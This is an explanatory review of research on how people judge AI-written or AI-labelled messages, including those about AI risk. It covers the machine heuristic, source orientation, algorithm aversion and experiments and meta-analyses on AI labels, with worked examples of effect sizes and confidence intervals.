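# AI systems as sources of messages about AI risk, and the machine heuristic

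## What does it mean for an AI system to be the source of a message about AI risk?

In March 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders used a smartphone to question Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, on camera about how personal data can be used to steer what people buy, believe and vote for (Carvão, 2026). A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which a company trains on vast amounts of text and then trains further to answer in the manner the company wants.

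The public used to hear warnings about AI from people such as researchers, campaigners and company heads. Many people now also read warnings written by AI systems, or ask a chatbot about the risks themselves. AI risk includes harms already under way, such as fraud and loss of privacy, and existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. People can check a claim about data collection against a company's published policy, but they can't check a forecast of extinction in this way, so they have to rely more on their judgement of the source.

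### Source, credibility and cues

The source of a message is whoever or whatever the audience thinks is speaking, which may differ from who produced the words. For example, a crowd treats the president as the source of a speech that a speechwriter wrote. The experiment in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) varied the source while keeping the producer the same. Each of 1,601 Americans read one short argument about a public policy. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every argument, and the researchers corrected only factual errors. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and didn't mention an author to the rest. Of those told the author was an AI, 94.6% believed it, as did 89.3% of those told it was a human.

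Source credibility is how far an audience thinks a source knows the truth (expertise) and will tell it (trustworthiness). A source can have one without the other. For example, someone might think a chatbot has absorbed nearly everything written about AI safety, but still suspect that the company behind it influenced its answer.

That suspicion raises the question of who is speaking. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that one user may take a chatbot's output as authoritative expertise while another takes the same words as scripted corporate messaging. Most persuasion experiments do not measure source orientation, which is whether a user feels addressed by the machine itself or by the people and company behind it.

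Wardle and colleagues also reread transcripts from DebunkBot, a chatbot that Costello and colleagues built in 2024 to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted because they thought the chatbot was naive. One told it that it was an AI model that "can't distinguish nuance" and took whatever people wrote down as true. This complaint is about the chatbot's expertise rather than its honesty, and it would apply equally to a chatbot trained on many alarming essays about AI.

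A cue is any feature of a message, other than its argument, that an audience uses to judge how good the message is, such as a byline, a university logo or a synthetic voice. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for turning a cue into a judgement, such as "experts are usually right". Psychologists have long held that people rely more on cues when they lack the time or motivation to weigh the argument. The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that whatever a machine produces is accurate and free of human bias.

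An AI label is a notice that AI wrote or helped to write a text. Nobody can be sure in advance whether this cue will help or hurt the message. It might suggest technical sophistication, or it might suggest that no responsible person stands behind the words. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires those who deploy AI-generated content to label it, while two US bills of 2023 with a similar aim did not pass. In a nine-country survey described in Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), 24% of respondents had seen an AI label in the past week.

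### Four ways an AI system can stand behind a warning

Suppose a campaigner asks a chatbot to draft a newspaper column calling for stricter safety tests, edits the draft and signs it. The AI produced most of the words, but readers see the campaigner as the source and judge the campaigner's credibility. They consider the AI only if somebody discloses its role or they guess it. When Gallegos and colleagues gave no author, 39% of readers guessed that a human had written the argument, 31% guessed that an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

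Suppose a website publishes an essay on how advanced AI might escape human control, labeled "written by AI". Every reader gets the same words and the same label. Experimenters like this arrangement because they can change the label while keeping the essay the same, so any difference between groups of readers must come from the label. Many studies of news, public health messages, appeals for donations and social media posts take this form, but very little of this research concerns AI risk. Gallegos and colleagues, for example, used arguments about geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes and the legal liability of social media platforms.

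A student who types "could AI wipe out humanity?" into a chatbot has chosen to ask a machine, so the answer needs no label. The answer also depends on how the student phrased the question and on what came earlier in the conversation, so two students may read quite different things. Wardle and colleagues stress that each exchange takes its own course, which the researcher who wrote the chatbot's instructions does not control. That makes it much harder to tell whether the speaker or the wording influenced someone. Search engines offer a milder version of this encounter, since they may show an AI-written summary above the results whether or not the person wanted one. In the survey that Simon describes, 57% of respondents had seen or used such answers in the past week.

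Viewers of the Sanders video saw Claude answer a politician's questions, not their own, in a video that the politician published. When a politician or a journalist quotes a chatbot, the audience has two sources to judge, the chatbot and the person who chose the questions and quoted the answers. Viewers who admire the senator may extend some of that trust to the chatbot, while those who dislike him may dismiss both, or may decide that the chatbot, unlike the senator, doesn't need to win reelection.

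A finding about one of these situations does not necessarily apply to the others. If a label lowers trust in an essay by a few points, it does not follow that the student distrusts the chatbot, since the student chose to ask for its opinion.

### How many people ask chatbots, and how far they trust the answers

Asking a chatbot for information has become common. Simon reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots and 42% use them to search for information.

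The figures on trust differ partly because they describe different people. Among people who had asked an AI system factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, according to Simon. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 20% of the general population trust news from chatbots. The gap is narrower among chatbot users, 44% of whom trust chatbot news, compared with 17% of non-users. Simon's figure also concerns looking up facts, while the Reuters Institute's concerns getting news.

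Some of the difference in trust between users and non-users is probably self-selection. Among Americans who do not use chatbots, 45% told Pew that distrust of the chatbots' accuracy was a major reason. Experience may also build trust, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot separate these effects. Trust does not seem to be why people use AI, however. Only 21% of respondents in Simon's survey said they use it because its information is more reliable than other sources, while 64% named speed and ease.

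These figures concern facts, advice and news in general, not answers about the dangers of AI. They suggest that the student who asks the question and the television viewer who sees an answer quoted differ on average. The student belongs to a group that mostly trusts chatbots, while the viewer comes from a public in which, in the United States, about half never use one.

### Believing the message and changing one's mind

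In an accuracy or trust rating, participants judge a text or its source after reading the text. Attitude change is how much their own view of the issue shifts. Researchers measure it by asking how strongly participants support a policy before and after they read the text, then calculating the difference. Gallegos and colleagues measured both participants' judgments and their attitude change, using separate questions on scales from 0 to 100.

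How highly readers rate a message need not match how much it influences them. A reader may rate an essay lower because of who wrote it and still learn a new argument from it. Another, who already agreed with the essay, may rate it very highly without changing their view at all. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ratings of the quality of political messages did not reliably correspond to how much those messages persuaded them.

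In a hypothetical study, 200 people read the same essay arguing that governments should require outside tests of powerful AI models before release. Half see an AI label on it, and the rest see no label. Before they read it, average support for the policy is 50 out of 100 in both groups.

| | No label | AI label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy rating after reading | 70 | 62 |
| Support before reading | 50 | 50 |
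| Support after reading | 58 | 58 |

The label lowered the essay's perceived accuracy by eight points. This is a credibility penalty, a drop in ratings of accuracy or trustworthiness when the same text carries an AI label. There is no persuasion penalty, or drop in attitude change, because support rose by eight points in both groups. A researcher who collected only one of these measures would conclude either that the label made readers warier (from the ratings) or that it did nothing (from the attitudes).

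Attitude change also has limits as a measure of persuasion. Experimenters usually take the second measurement within minutes of the first. Wardle and colleagues want the word "persuasion" to cover more, including whether a belief lasts and whether people act on it.

### Reading the numbers

Support in the Gallegos experiment rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so the average does not mean that about 10% of readers changed sides. Some of the rise may have happened simply because people answered the same question twice. The experiment could not measure this drift because every participant read an argument, which left no group for comparison. The drift should be about the same for each label, so comparisons between labels avoid this problem.

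The topic also matters. Gallegos and colleagues chose issues on which few people hold firm views, because weakly held views are easier to shift. AI is not obviously such an issue, since 63% of Americans in the Pew survey already thought it was advancing too quickly.

Studies often use different scales, and a standardised effect size puts them on a common footing. The usual one, written *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average:

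*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If the accuracy ratings in the invented case have a standard deviation of 20 points, the eight-point penalty gives *d* = 8/20 = 0.4. By a common convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. At 0.4, the ratings of the two essays still overlap a great deal. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the unlabelled essay would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the labelled one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

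A confidence interval shows how uncertain a sample average is. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. With 100 readers in each group, the interval around the eight-point credibility penalty runs from roughly 2.5 to 13.5 points. It excludes zero, so researchers would call the difference statistically significant. Four times as many readers would halve the interval's width.

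Confidence intervals matter most when a study finds no significant difference. In the invented case, the persuasion penalty was exactly zero, but if individual changes in support have a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval runs from about −4 to +4. The data would be compatible with a true penalty of four points, which is half the essay's effect. So a finding of "no significant difference" in a study of 200 people is weak evidence that there is no difference.

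The Gallegos experiment was eight times larger and found no significant effect of the labels on accuracy ratings or attitudes. Readers who thought an AI had written the argument moved 1.04 points less than readers who thought a human expert had, with an interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. That result is compatible with a persuasion penalty of two or three points, out of an average movement of just under ten, but hard to reconcile with a penalty of five.

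## What is the machine heuristic, and when do people apply it?

In the early 1990s, researchers at Stanford University began to find that people treat computers much as they treat each other. In his 1992 talk *Computers Are Social Actors*, Clifford Nass, a sociologist who had worked as a computer scientist, presented this as a new paradigm for studying how people use machines. He took findings about how people behave towards each other and tested whether they held when a computer replaced one of the people. In one experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who typed their ratings into that same computer were kinder than those who used a different computer or pencil and paper, just as people are kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion.

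Xu (2021) lists politeness, gender and team membership among the social rules that people followed in these experiments. Nass and Byron Reeves called the general claim the media equation, and the communication textbook A First Look quotes their view that it "applies to everyone, it applies often, and it is highly consequential".

Taken literally, this would mean that readers give a text the same credit whether they think a person or a computer is behind it. Nass and S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, ran an experiment in which readers didn't. Everyone read identical online news stories. The researchers told some participants that news editors had chosen the stories, and told others that other users, the participants themselves or the computer had done so. Participants rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they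 thought editors had. (Their favourite source overall was other users.)

Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, attributed the difference between the computer and the editors to the machine heuristic, the assumption that when a machine chooses a story, the choice must be objective and free from ideological bias. This was a guess made after the experiment, which hadn't measured what participants believed about machines, and Sundar wrote only that the heuristic was "probably" the reason. The computer also only picked the stories. It is easy to see why people would think such a program has no political bias, but less obvious that they would think the same of a program that writes essays.

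### From cue to judgement

MAIN stands for modality (the form of the output, such as text or video), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity (how far users can act on the medium) and navigability (how they move around in it). Digital media have these features to differing degrees, and Sundar argued that each feature carries its own cues to credibility.

Agency is the feature that matters for AI authorship. Suppose a website puts the notice "written by AI" above an article on mortgage rates. The notice is the cue that brings to mind a rule the reader already holds, that machines are accurate and impartial. The reader applies the rule without considering the article's quality and concludes that the figures are probably right, perhaps before reaching the second paragraph.

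Sundar borrowed three conditions for applying the machine heuristic from social psychology. The reader must be aware of the cue when making the judgement. The heuristic must be accessible, so that it comes to mind easily, usually because the reader has used it often. It must also be applicable to the judgement at hand. A belief that machines calculate correctly applies to interest payments but hardly to whether an obituary is moving, and when the subject is AI itself, a reader may doubt that the machine is neutral. If any condition fails, the heuristic has no effect. A null result is therefore hard to interpret, because participants may have missed the cue, may not hold the heuristic, or may hold it but see no use for it.

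People can also use a heuristic while thinking carefully. Sundar's example is a reader who sees that the American Medical Association recommends safe-sex practices and reasons that casual sex must therefore be quite common. More often, in Sundar's account, people don't notice that they are using a heuristic and can report only that the message feels credible. Researchers therefore can't simply ask people whether they used the machine heuristic.

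The same interface may also prompt a competing rule, which Sundar called the social presence heuristic. A voice, a face or a personality can make users feel they are dealing with a social being. He expected the two heuristics to "toggle", with the machine heuristic raising credibility in tasks such as choosing news and social presence raising it in emotional ones. His example of social presence was Ramona, an online chatbot of the 2000s that new users readily confided in. Today's chatbots supply both kinds of cue, because they are obviously computer programs but write friendly prose in the first person. The 2008 theory therefore makes no single prediction about them.

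### A test with flight bookings

In 2019, Sundar and Kim tested whether the machine heuristic affects behaviour by having 160 people make airline reservations through either a machine or a human agent. People were more likely to reveal their credit card information to the machine. The researchers also measured how strongly each person already believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. People who held this belief strongly disclosed more to the machine than those who held it weakly, but the two groups did not differ in what they disclosed to the human.

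This pattern, in which one variable (here the belief) changes the size of another's effect, is called moderation. It is better evidence for a heuristic than the overall gap between machine and human, because that gap has many possible causes. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Share who disclose their card details | Machine agent | Human agent | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong belief in the rule | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
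| Weak belief in the rule | 52% | 50% | 2 points |

A stored rule about machines predicts a difference in the machine column and none in the human column. If people avoided giving a card number to a human only because a human could copy and misuse it, there would be a similar gap in both rows. If people who trust machines were simply trusting in general, they would disclose more to the human as well, and the figures in the "human agent" column would differ. Researchers test the difference between the gaps, which here is 20 − 2 = 18 points.

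The test still leaves some doubt. Sundar and Kim measured the belief but did not assign it at random, so people who hold it may differ in other ways. Someone who books every holiday online, for example, may both think well of machines and type in card numbers out of habit. The sample was also small for this purpose. If 160 people fall evenly into the four cells, each cell has 40, and the margin of error on the difference between gaps is about 0.6 standard deviations, so only a large effect would show up reliably.

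Handing over a card number also differs from believing a claim. The rule in the flight experiment was about security, while the rule in the 2008 chapter was about bias. A customer might trust a bank's computer to protect her card number and still ignore its forecast of house prices.

### What people believe about machines

For some years, researchers had no agreed way to measure how strongly someone holds the machine heuristic. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, built a scale from three surveys of 1,129 people. They drew up possible items from their own definition of the concept and from 270 people's answers to open questions about machines. They then gave the items to 448 people and used exploratory factor analysis, a method that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together. Finally, they checked whether the same grouping of items fitted a new sample of 411 people.

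Yang and Sundar kept seven items as a measure of how strongly a person holds the belief. They also found six sets of words that people use to describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. They treat these sets as formative indicators, meaning that the descriptions help to make up the belief, whereas people's answers to the seven items result from it.

"Expert", "efficient" and "fair" fit a rule that machines are accurate and unbiased. "Rigid" can be favorable or unfavorable, because a machine that can't make exceptions may appeal to someone who wants every tax return handled alike but worry someone with an unusual medical history. "Superfluous" suggests that the machine adds nothing worth having. So a cue that brings machines to mind won't necessarily make people think well of the text.

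Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agency in Fact-Checking*, distinguish the positive machine heuristic described so far from a negative one, the belief that AI is mechanical and too simple for tasks that need human nuance or empathy. One person can hold both beliefs. Below, "machine heuristic" alone still means the positive one. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 US adults misinformation warnings from an AI or a human fact-checker. Trust depended on how far the interface prompted people to think that the algorithm is more objective and precise than a human, and how far it prompted them to think that the algorithm lacks human judgement. An explanation based on evidence was more likely to prompt the second thought than one based on tell-tale features of fake news, even though users understood the evidence-based explanation better. A clearer explanation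 of how an AI reached a verdict may thus remind people of what they think it can't do.

The positive machine heuristic is partly a belief about humans, so a source "free of human bias" appeals most to people who think human bias is the problem. Lan and colleagues asked 506 people to respond to a news story about a conspiracy theory, varying whether the author and the fact-checker were human or AI. Among people inclined to see conspiracies, AI fact-checkers could increase the intention to act against the story's influence, for instance by warning others. This effect worked through the positive heuristic. The researchers' explanation is that such people distrust human motives and see an AI as having none.

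However, prompting the positive machine heuristic does not always lead people to rate a message more highly. In another online experiment, 480 people saw corrections from a human, an AI or both together. The AI's corrections prompted the heuristic more strongly than the human's, but participants rated the AI's corrections lower in quality. Pairing the human with the AI raised the perceived quality of the corrections.

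Having both a positive and a negative machine heuristic makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute. Sundar used the machine heuristic to explain why readers preferred a computer's choice of news. Long (2025) uses it to help explain why people dislike health messages when they know an AI was involved, arguing that people think machines lack empathy and moral agency. If researchers can choose between the two versions after seeing the data, they can explain any result. The theory makes predictions only if researchers measure both beliefs and say beforehand which one a given text should bring to mind.

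### When people prefer a human, and when they prefer an algorithm

Algorithm aversion, a finding from research on decision-making, looks like the opposite of the machine heuristic. It is a preference for human over algorithmic judgement even when the algorithm does as well or better. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. After seeing both make the same mistake, people lost confidence in the model faster than in the human.

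Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the reverse. They asked people to estimate, for example, a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's future chart position, then gave them advice and let them revise. People moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

Differences between the two experiments partly explain their results. The aversion appeared after people had watched the algorithm make errors, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants received algorithmic advice without a record of past mistakes. In Logg and colleagues' work, the preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

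People's trust in algorithms also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than with tasks that seem objective, such as analysing data. Describing a task as one that benefits from measurable facts made it seem more objective, and people became more willing to give it to an algorithm. Warnings about AI don't fit neatly into either category, since they usually combine a forecast with a view on what ought to happen.

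Aversion to machines after they make errors may even follow from the machine heuristic. Someone who believes that machines are accurate has reason to be surprised by a wrong answer, and one clear mistake counts heavily against that belief. People don't expect the same accuracy from human forecasters, so a human who makes the same mistake loses less trust. If so, the heuristic would increase readers' trust in a machine they know little about but reduce it once they have seen the machine make mistakes. The heuristic could therefore reduce trust in chatbots, which many people use every week and have seen make mistakes.

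### Lee's objection

Eun-Ju Lee, a media psychologist at Seoul National University, points out that the computers-as-social-actors research and the machine heuristic contradict each other. Lee says this in *Minding the source*, an interview published by Lin and Chang (2025) about Lee's 2024 article of the same name.

According to Nass's research, people treat computers like people because they respond mindlessly, out of habit and without thinking about what they are dealing with. If so, the less people think, the smaller the difference should be between their responses to a human and to a machine. But people also rely on heuristics most when they put little effort into thinking. If the machine heuristic is an ordinary mental shortcut, the difference should grow as people think less. Researchers have used both of these contradictory explanations, often for the same sort of experiment.

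Lee's solution is that people apply the machine heuristic only when they are aware of the source. People reading an ordinary, fluent text don't think about who or what wrote it, so they don't apply their beliefs about machines. They start to do so when something unexpected draws their attention to the source. For example, someone might read half a page of a chatbot's travel advice as if a friend had sent it, come across a museum that closed years ago, and only then think about what chatbots are good and bad at. By then, the belief that comes to mind may well be a negative one.

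If Lee is right, many experiments prompt people to think about the source of a message, which they seldom do elsewhere. Participants who read an AI label and then answer twelve questions about the AI's trustworthiness have to think about the source, but a commuter skimming the same text on a phone may never do so. Lee stresses that the model still needs empirical testing and may turn out to be wrong.

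Sundar does not seem to have answered directly. Penn State's list of his publications includes dozens of works from 2023 to May 2026, and none of the titles reads like a reply. He gives part of an answer in his 2008 chapter, where he allows that people can use heuristics deliberately and that the machine heuristic can give way to social presence. But he says little about when it gives way, apart from the kind of content involved, whereas Lee names a condition that experimenters can vary.

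Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, based an experiment on Lee's theory. Participants judged news articles and social media posts that had either an AI or a human byline. They found texts with either byline about equally credible, with a slight advantage for humans in the social media posts, and relied on similar cues to judge both. Their prior attitudes to AI made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with a strong machine heuristic, positive or negative. The results fit Lee's account if nothing in the texts violated participants' expectations, but they also fit the simpler view that people no longer care much who wrote such texts. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the author and, independently, whether the text contains something readers don't expect.

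### Who the user thinks is speaking

The machine heuristic can help a text only if the reader takes the machine to be its source. A sceptic could say that participants in the politeness experiments were being polite to the programmer, not the computer. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested that explanation in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. In their first study, all participants had an identical interaction with computers, but some were told they were dealing with computers and others with the software's programmers. The two groups responded differently, which would not be expected if people always had the programmer in mind. A second study replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room, and again found differences. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source.

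These results on source orientation rule out that users always think of a hidden human, but leave open how often they do, particularly with a product whose maker is in the news every week. The computer of 2000 also had no name or manner of its own. When Guzman later interviewed people about voice assistants on their phones, such as Siri, they felt they were communicating with technology, but they differed on which part. Some heard the voice of the phone, while others heard an assistant that was somehow in the phone and separate from it.

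Solomon and Wash argue in *Understanding User Source Orientation* that using any connected device involves many sources, including the hardware, the browser, the engineers, the company and the advertisers. Nobody can attend to all of these, so users orient to a few at a time. Their orientation can therefore change within a single conversation. A woman who asks a chatbot to compare three electric cars may think of it as a neutral machine until it recommends one that its parent company sells. The same program is still writing the text, but she now applies a rule about companies, such as "firms promote their own products", instead of a rule about machines.

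A weakness of many experiments on AI authorship is that average ratings don't show why participants distrust a text. Two participants may give an AI-labelled text the same low rating, one because they think machines make things up and the other because they distrust technology companies. A better model might reassure the first participant but would not reassure the second.

### Whether the rule carries over to chatbots

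People had reasons to believe that machines are accurate. A calculator follows fixed steps and gives the same answer every time, no matter who is asking. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, depend on how the user phrases the question, and are sometimes confidently worded but wrong. Experiments since 2024 give some indication of whether people extend their belief in machine accuracy to chatbots.

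In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short tweet, either accurate or inaccurate, from a human journalist or an AI news bot. The source had no significant effect on ratings of credibility, objectivity, bias or accuracy. Across the whole sample, people who believed in the machine heuristic gave higher ratings. Ratings of the human and AI sources differed only among strong believers, in an analysis the researchers ran after seeing the main results.

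The researchers call this the "evanishing effect": people recognise the cue but no longer judge by it. The result looks worse for the theory than that name suggests when compared with the flight experiment, where belief in the rule made no difference to how people treated the human. If people who believe the rule give higher ratings whatever the source, their belief may partly reflect a general readiness to trust what they read. The lack of an overall difference between human and AI is less informative, because with 233 people the margin of error on that difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to hide a small effect in either direction.

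In a larger German experiment in February 2024, 1,059 adults read the same advice about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to a chatbot called ChatAI or to a human scientist. Readers rated the scientist as more objective and more trustworthy, although the researchers had expected the chatbot to seem more objective and therefore more trustworthy. The scientist averaged 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Differences in perceived objectivity accounted for most of that gap. So readers did care about objectivity, as the machine heuristic assumes, but they did not think the chatbot was more objective. However, ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness were so closely related that participants may hardly have distinguished the two.

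The same experiment tested Sundar's expectation that a human-like interface weakens the impression of objectivity. Half the participants saw the whole text at once under headings, and the other half watched it unfold as a chat with typing indicators. Participants rated the unfolding chat as more objective for both the chatbot and the scientist.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar and Tripto (2026) had 505 people read texts, some of which contained logical fallacies. Readers were more easily taken in by a fallacy when the text was labelled as written by a human, or by a human with AI assistance, than when it was labelled as written by an AI. They also trusted the human-labelled texts more. The AI label seems to have made readers more careful, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they still assumed that machines reason accurately.

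In one experiment, however, 551 US adults who wanted clarification on a politicised issue found AI summaries in search results and ChatGPT answers more credible than a news article by a human. The formats also differed, so the source may not fully explain the result. But the human here was a journalist writing on a divisive subject, whereas the German readers had a scientist explaining sunscreen. People who expect a journalist to take sides have a reason to rely on the rule that machines don't, much like the conspiracy-minded participants in Lan and colleagues' experiment, while people who already trust the scientist don't need that rule.

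How much an AI benefits from the machine heuristic may therefore depend more on which human it replaces than on what people think of AI. Researchers could test this by giving one group of readers the same text attributed to a chatbot, a scientist and a party politician. To find out whether the heuristic itself has weakened, they would also need to include an older machine. They could attribute the same figures to a calculator and a chatbot, after measuring readers' belief in the heuristic with Yang and Sundar's seven items.

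## Do people believe a text less when they are told that AI wrote it?

On average, people believe a text slightly less when they are told that an AI wrote it. A 2026 meta-analysis by Kim, Lee and Park pooled 41 effect sizes from 31 studies in which people rated news stories labeled as written by either an AI or a human. The AI label lowered both message credibility (how far readers believed the story) and source credibility. Both effects were small but statistically significant.

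An earlier meta-analysis of 30 experiments, Wang and Huang's *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (2024), also found that readers rated news as slightly less credible when they thought a machine had written it. Their more general evaluations of the articles did not fall overall, but did fall for news about social and political topics. A warning about AI that calls for new laws would belong with those topics, though researchers have hardly ever tested one.

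### Whether the true author matters

Experimenters can put an AI label on a human-written text and a human label on an AI-written one. Kim and colleagues found that the AI label lowered ratings more when a human had actually written the article. They had also expected the label's effect to depend on how far the topic involved values and on participants' source orientation, but neither made a statistically significant difference. Wang and Huang found instead that the AI label lowered general evaluations more when a machine had written the article. The two results concern different ratings, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they give little reason to think that the true author matters in a consistent way.

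Comparing studies is a weak way to tell whether the effect of an AI label depends on who actually wrote the text. Studies that use human-written articles may differ from those that use AI-written ones in topic, country or year, and any of these could explain a difference in results. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) avoided this problem by randomly varying whether people saw a news story's original headline or one by ChatGPT, and whether it had an AI label. The label lowered ratings by about the same amount for both versions. So readers seem to react to the label rather than to a mismatch between the label and the writing, at least for text as short as a headline.

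### Why some reviewers find no general penalty

*When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of news and did not find a consistent penalty for AI authorship. Of the 28 studies with a usable comparison of credibility, most found either no difference between AI and human authors or a difference only under certain conditions. Of the 15 with a usable comparison of trust, most again found no general difference, though several found less trust in AI authors and none clearly found more.

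Counting studies in this way can hide a small effect. The median study in the review had about 336 participants. If an experiment of that size divides people equally between an AI label and a human label, the standard error of *d* (the typical size of its sampling error) is about 2/√336 = 0.11. A true penalty of *d* = 0.2 would reach statistical significance in only about 45% of such studies, so more than half would be counted as finding no difference. A meta-analysis can detect a penalty of this size because it combines the samples.

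The results on trust fit a small loss of trust better than no effect, since with no effect, chance should produce positive findings about as often as negative ones. But Licenji and Hoxha have good reason to stress that the effect depends on how AI authorship is disclosed. Readers were more likely to be sceptical when the notice implied full automation and did not mention a responsible human, and a pooled average hides such differences.

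### How much reactions to AI vary

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from consumer research on 76,142 people. On average, people responded less favourably to an AI than to a human (*d* = −0.21). Most of the studies concern services and advice in areas such as finance, health care and management rather than messages, so this figure is only a rough guide to how people judge an AI-written text.

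The average of −0.21 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.29 to −0.14, so it is almost certainly negative. The true effect in a new study would probably lie within the prediction interval, which runs from −1.20 to 0.78. This interval is much wider because the true effect varies between settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the true effects follow a bell curve, people would respond better to the AI than to the human in about a third of settings.

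Reactions also differ by type of response and have changed over time. The table gives the average *d* for each period, and a negative number means people responded less favourably to the AI.

| Period | Judgements of competence or performance | Feelings | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2010 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
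| 2020 onwards | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the latest period, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans, with a confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.16, so any penalty was small at most. People's feelings and behaviour towards AI were still slightly negative. The newest articles in the collection date from 2023, so few participants can have had much experience with chatbots.

If the same pattern holds for texts, an AI label should now do less harm to a source's perceived expertise than to its perceived trustworthiness, which depends more on feelings.

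People responded worse to AI than to human experts (*d* = −0.27), but about as well to AI as to humans who weren't experts (0.01). About four-fifths of the effect sizes came from comparisons with experts, so the overall average mostly describes how AI compares with them. Readers might therefore believe an AI-written essay on AI risk less than one by a safety researcher, but no less than one by an anonymous blogger.

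People penalised AI about twice as heavily when they judged both an AI and a human (−0.38) as when they judged only one (−0.19). Altay and Gilardi describe a similar result from an earlier American experiment, in which human-written headlines carried AI labels. The AI label lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when each participant saw only one kind of label, and by 3.63 points when they saw both AI and human labels. An AI label may therefore reduce belief in a text more in a social media feed, where human posts surround it, than on a website where everything comes from AI.

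### A test on the British public

Most experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, and these volunteers may react differently from the wider public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead used a mid-2024 survey of 3,861 people from a British panel that recruits its members by choosing postal addresses at random.

All participants read an article, designed to look like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The rest saw no label.

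The label lowered the article's average accuracy rating by 0.163 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 4.1% of the range. That is about the drop we would see if one reader in six rated the article a point lower and the rest ignored the label. Readers were also slightly less interested in learning more about the policy, by 3.2% of that scale's range. The label did not significantly change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation.

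The label came at the end, so most people had presumably read the article before they noticed it. The penalty probably comes from people reconsidering the article afterward rather than reading it more suspiciously. A label at the top, where many websites would put it, could have a different effect.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the penalty was larger for one-sided arguments. Some participants read an article that gave only the benefits of basic income, while others read one that also gave the costs. The label's effect on perceived accuracy was about the same for both articles. This result is relevant to warnings about AI, which usually argue for one side, but the researchers tested only one topic, basic income.

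Half the participants first read a short passage explaining what generative AI is and that news organisations had started using it. The researchers expected the passage to increase the penalty, but it reduced it by 0.160 points. The two groups were almost equal in size, so the penalty must have been about 0.24 points without the passage and 0.08 points with it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the passage made AI-written news seem more normal. In their study, 53% of participants said they had heard at most a small amount about generative AI or weren't sure how much they had heard. If unfamiliarity caused much of the penalty, it has probably shrunk since 2024 because more people now use chatbots. But the passage's effect was one of many interactions the researchers tested, and the only significant one for perceived accuracy, so it could be due to chance. The label also named ChatGPT, so some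 of the penalty may reflect opinions of that product rather than of AI in general.

### What readers think the label means

An AI label could mean that a journalist used a chatbot to correct the grammar, or that a program wrote and published the article by itself. Altay and Gilardi investigated which of these meanings readers assume.

In a 2023 experiment, 1,976 Americans rated 16 headlines, half true and half false, for accuracy or for how willing they would be to share them. An AI label lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a label marking a headline as false lowered them by 9.33 points. The AI label made readers a little more doubtful, but they didn't treat it as a sign that the headline was untrue.

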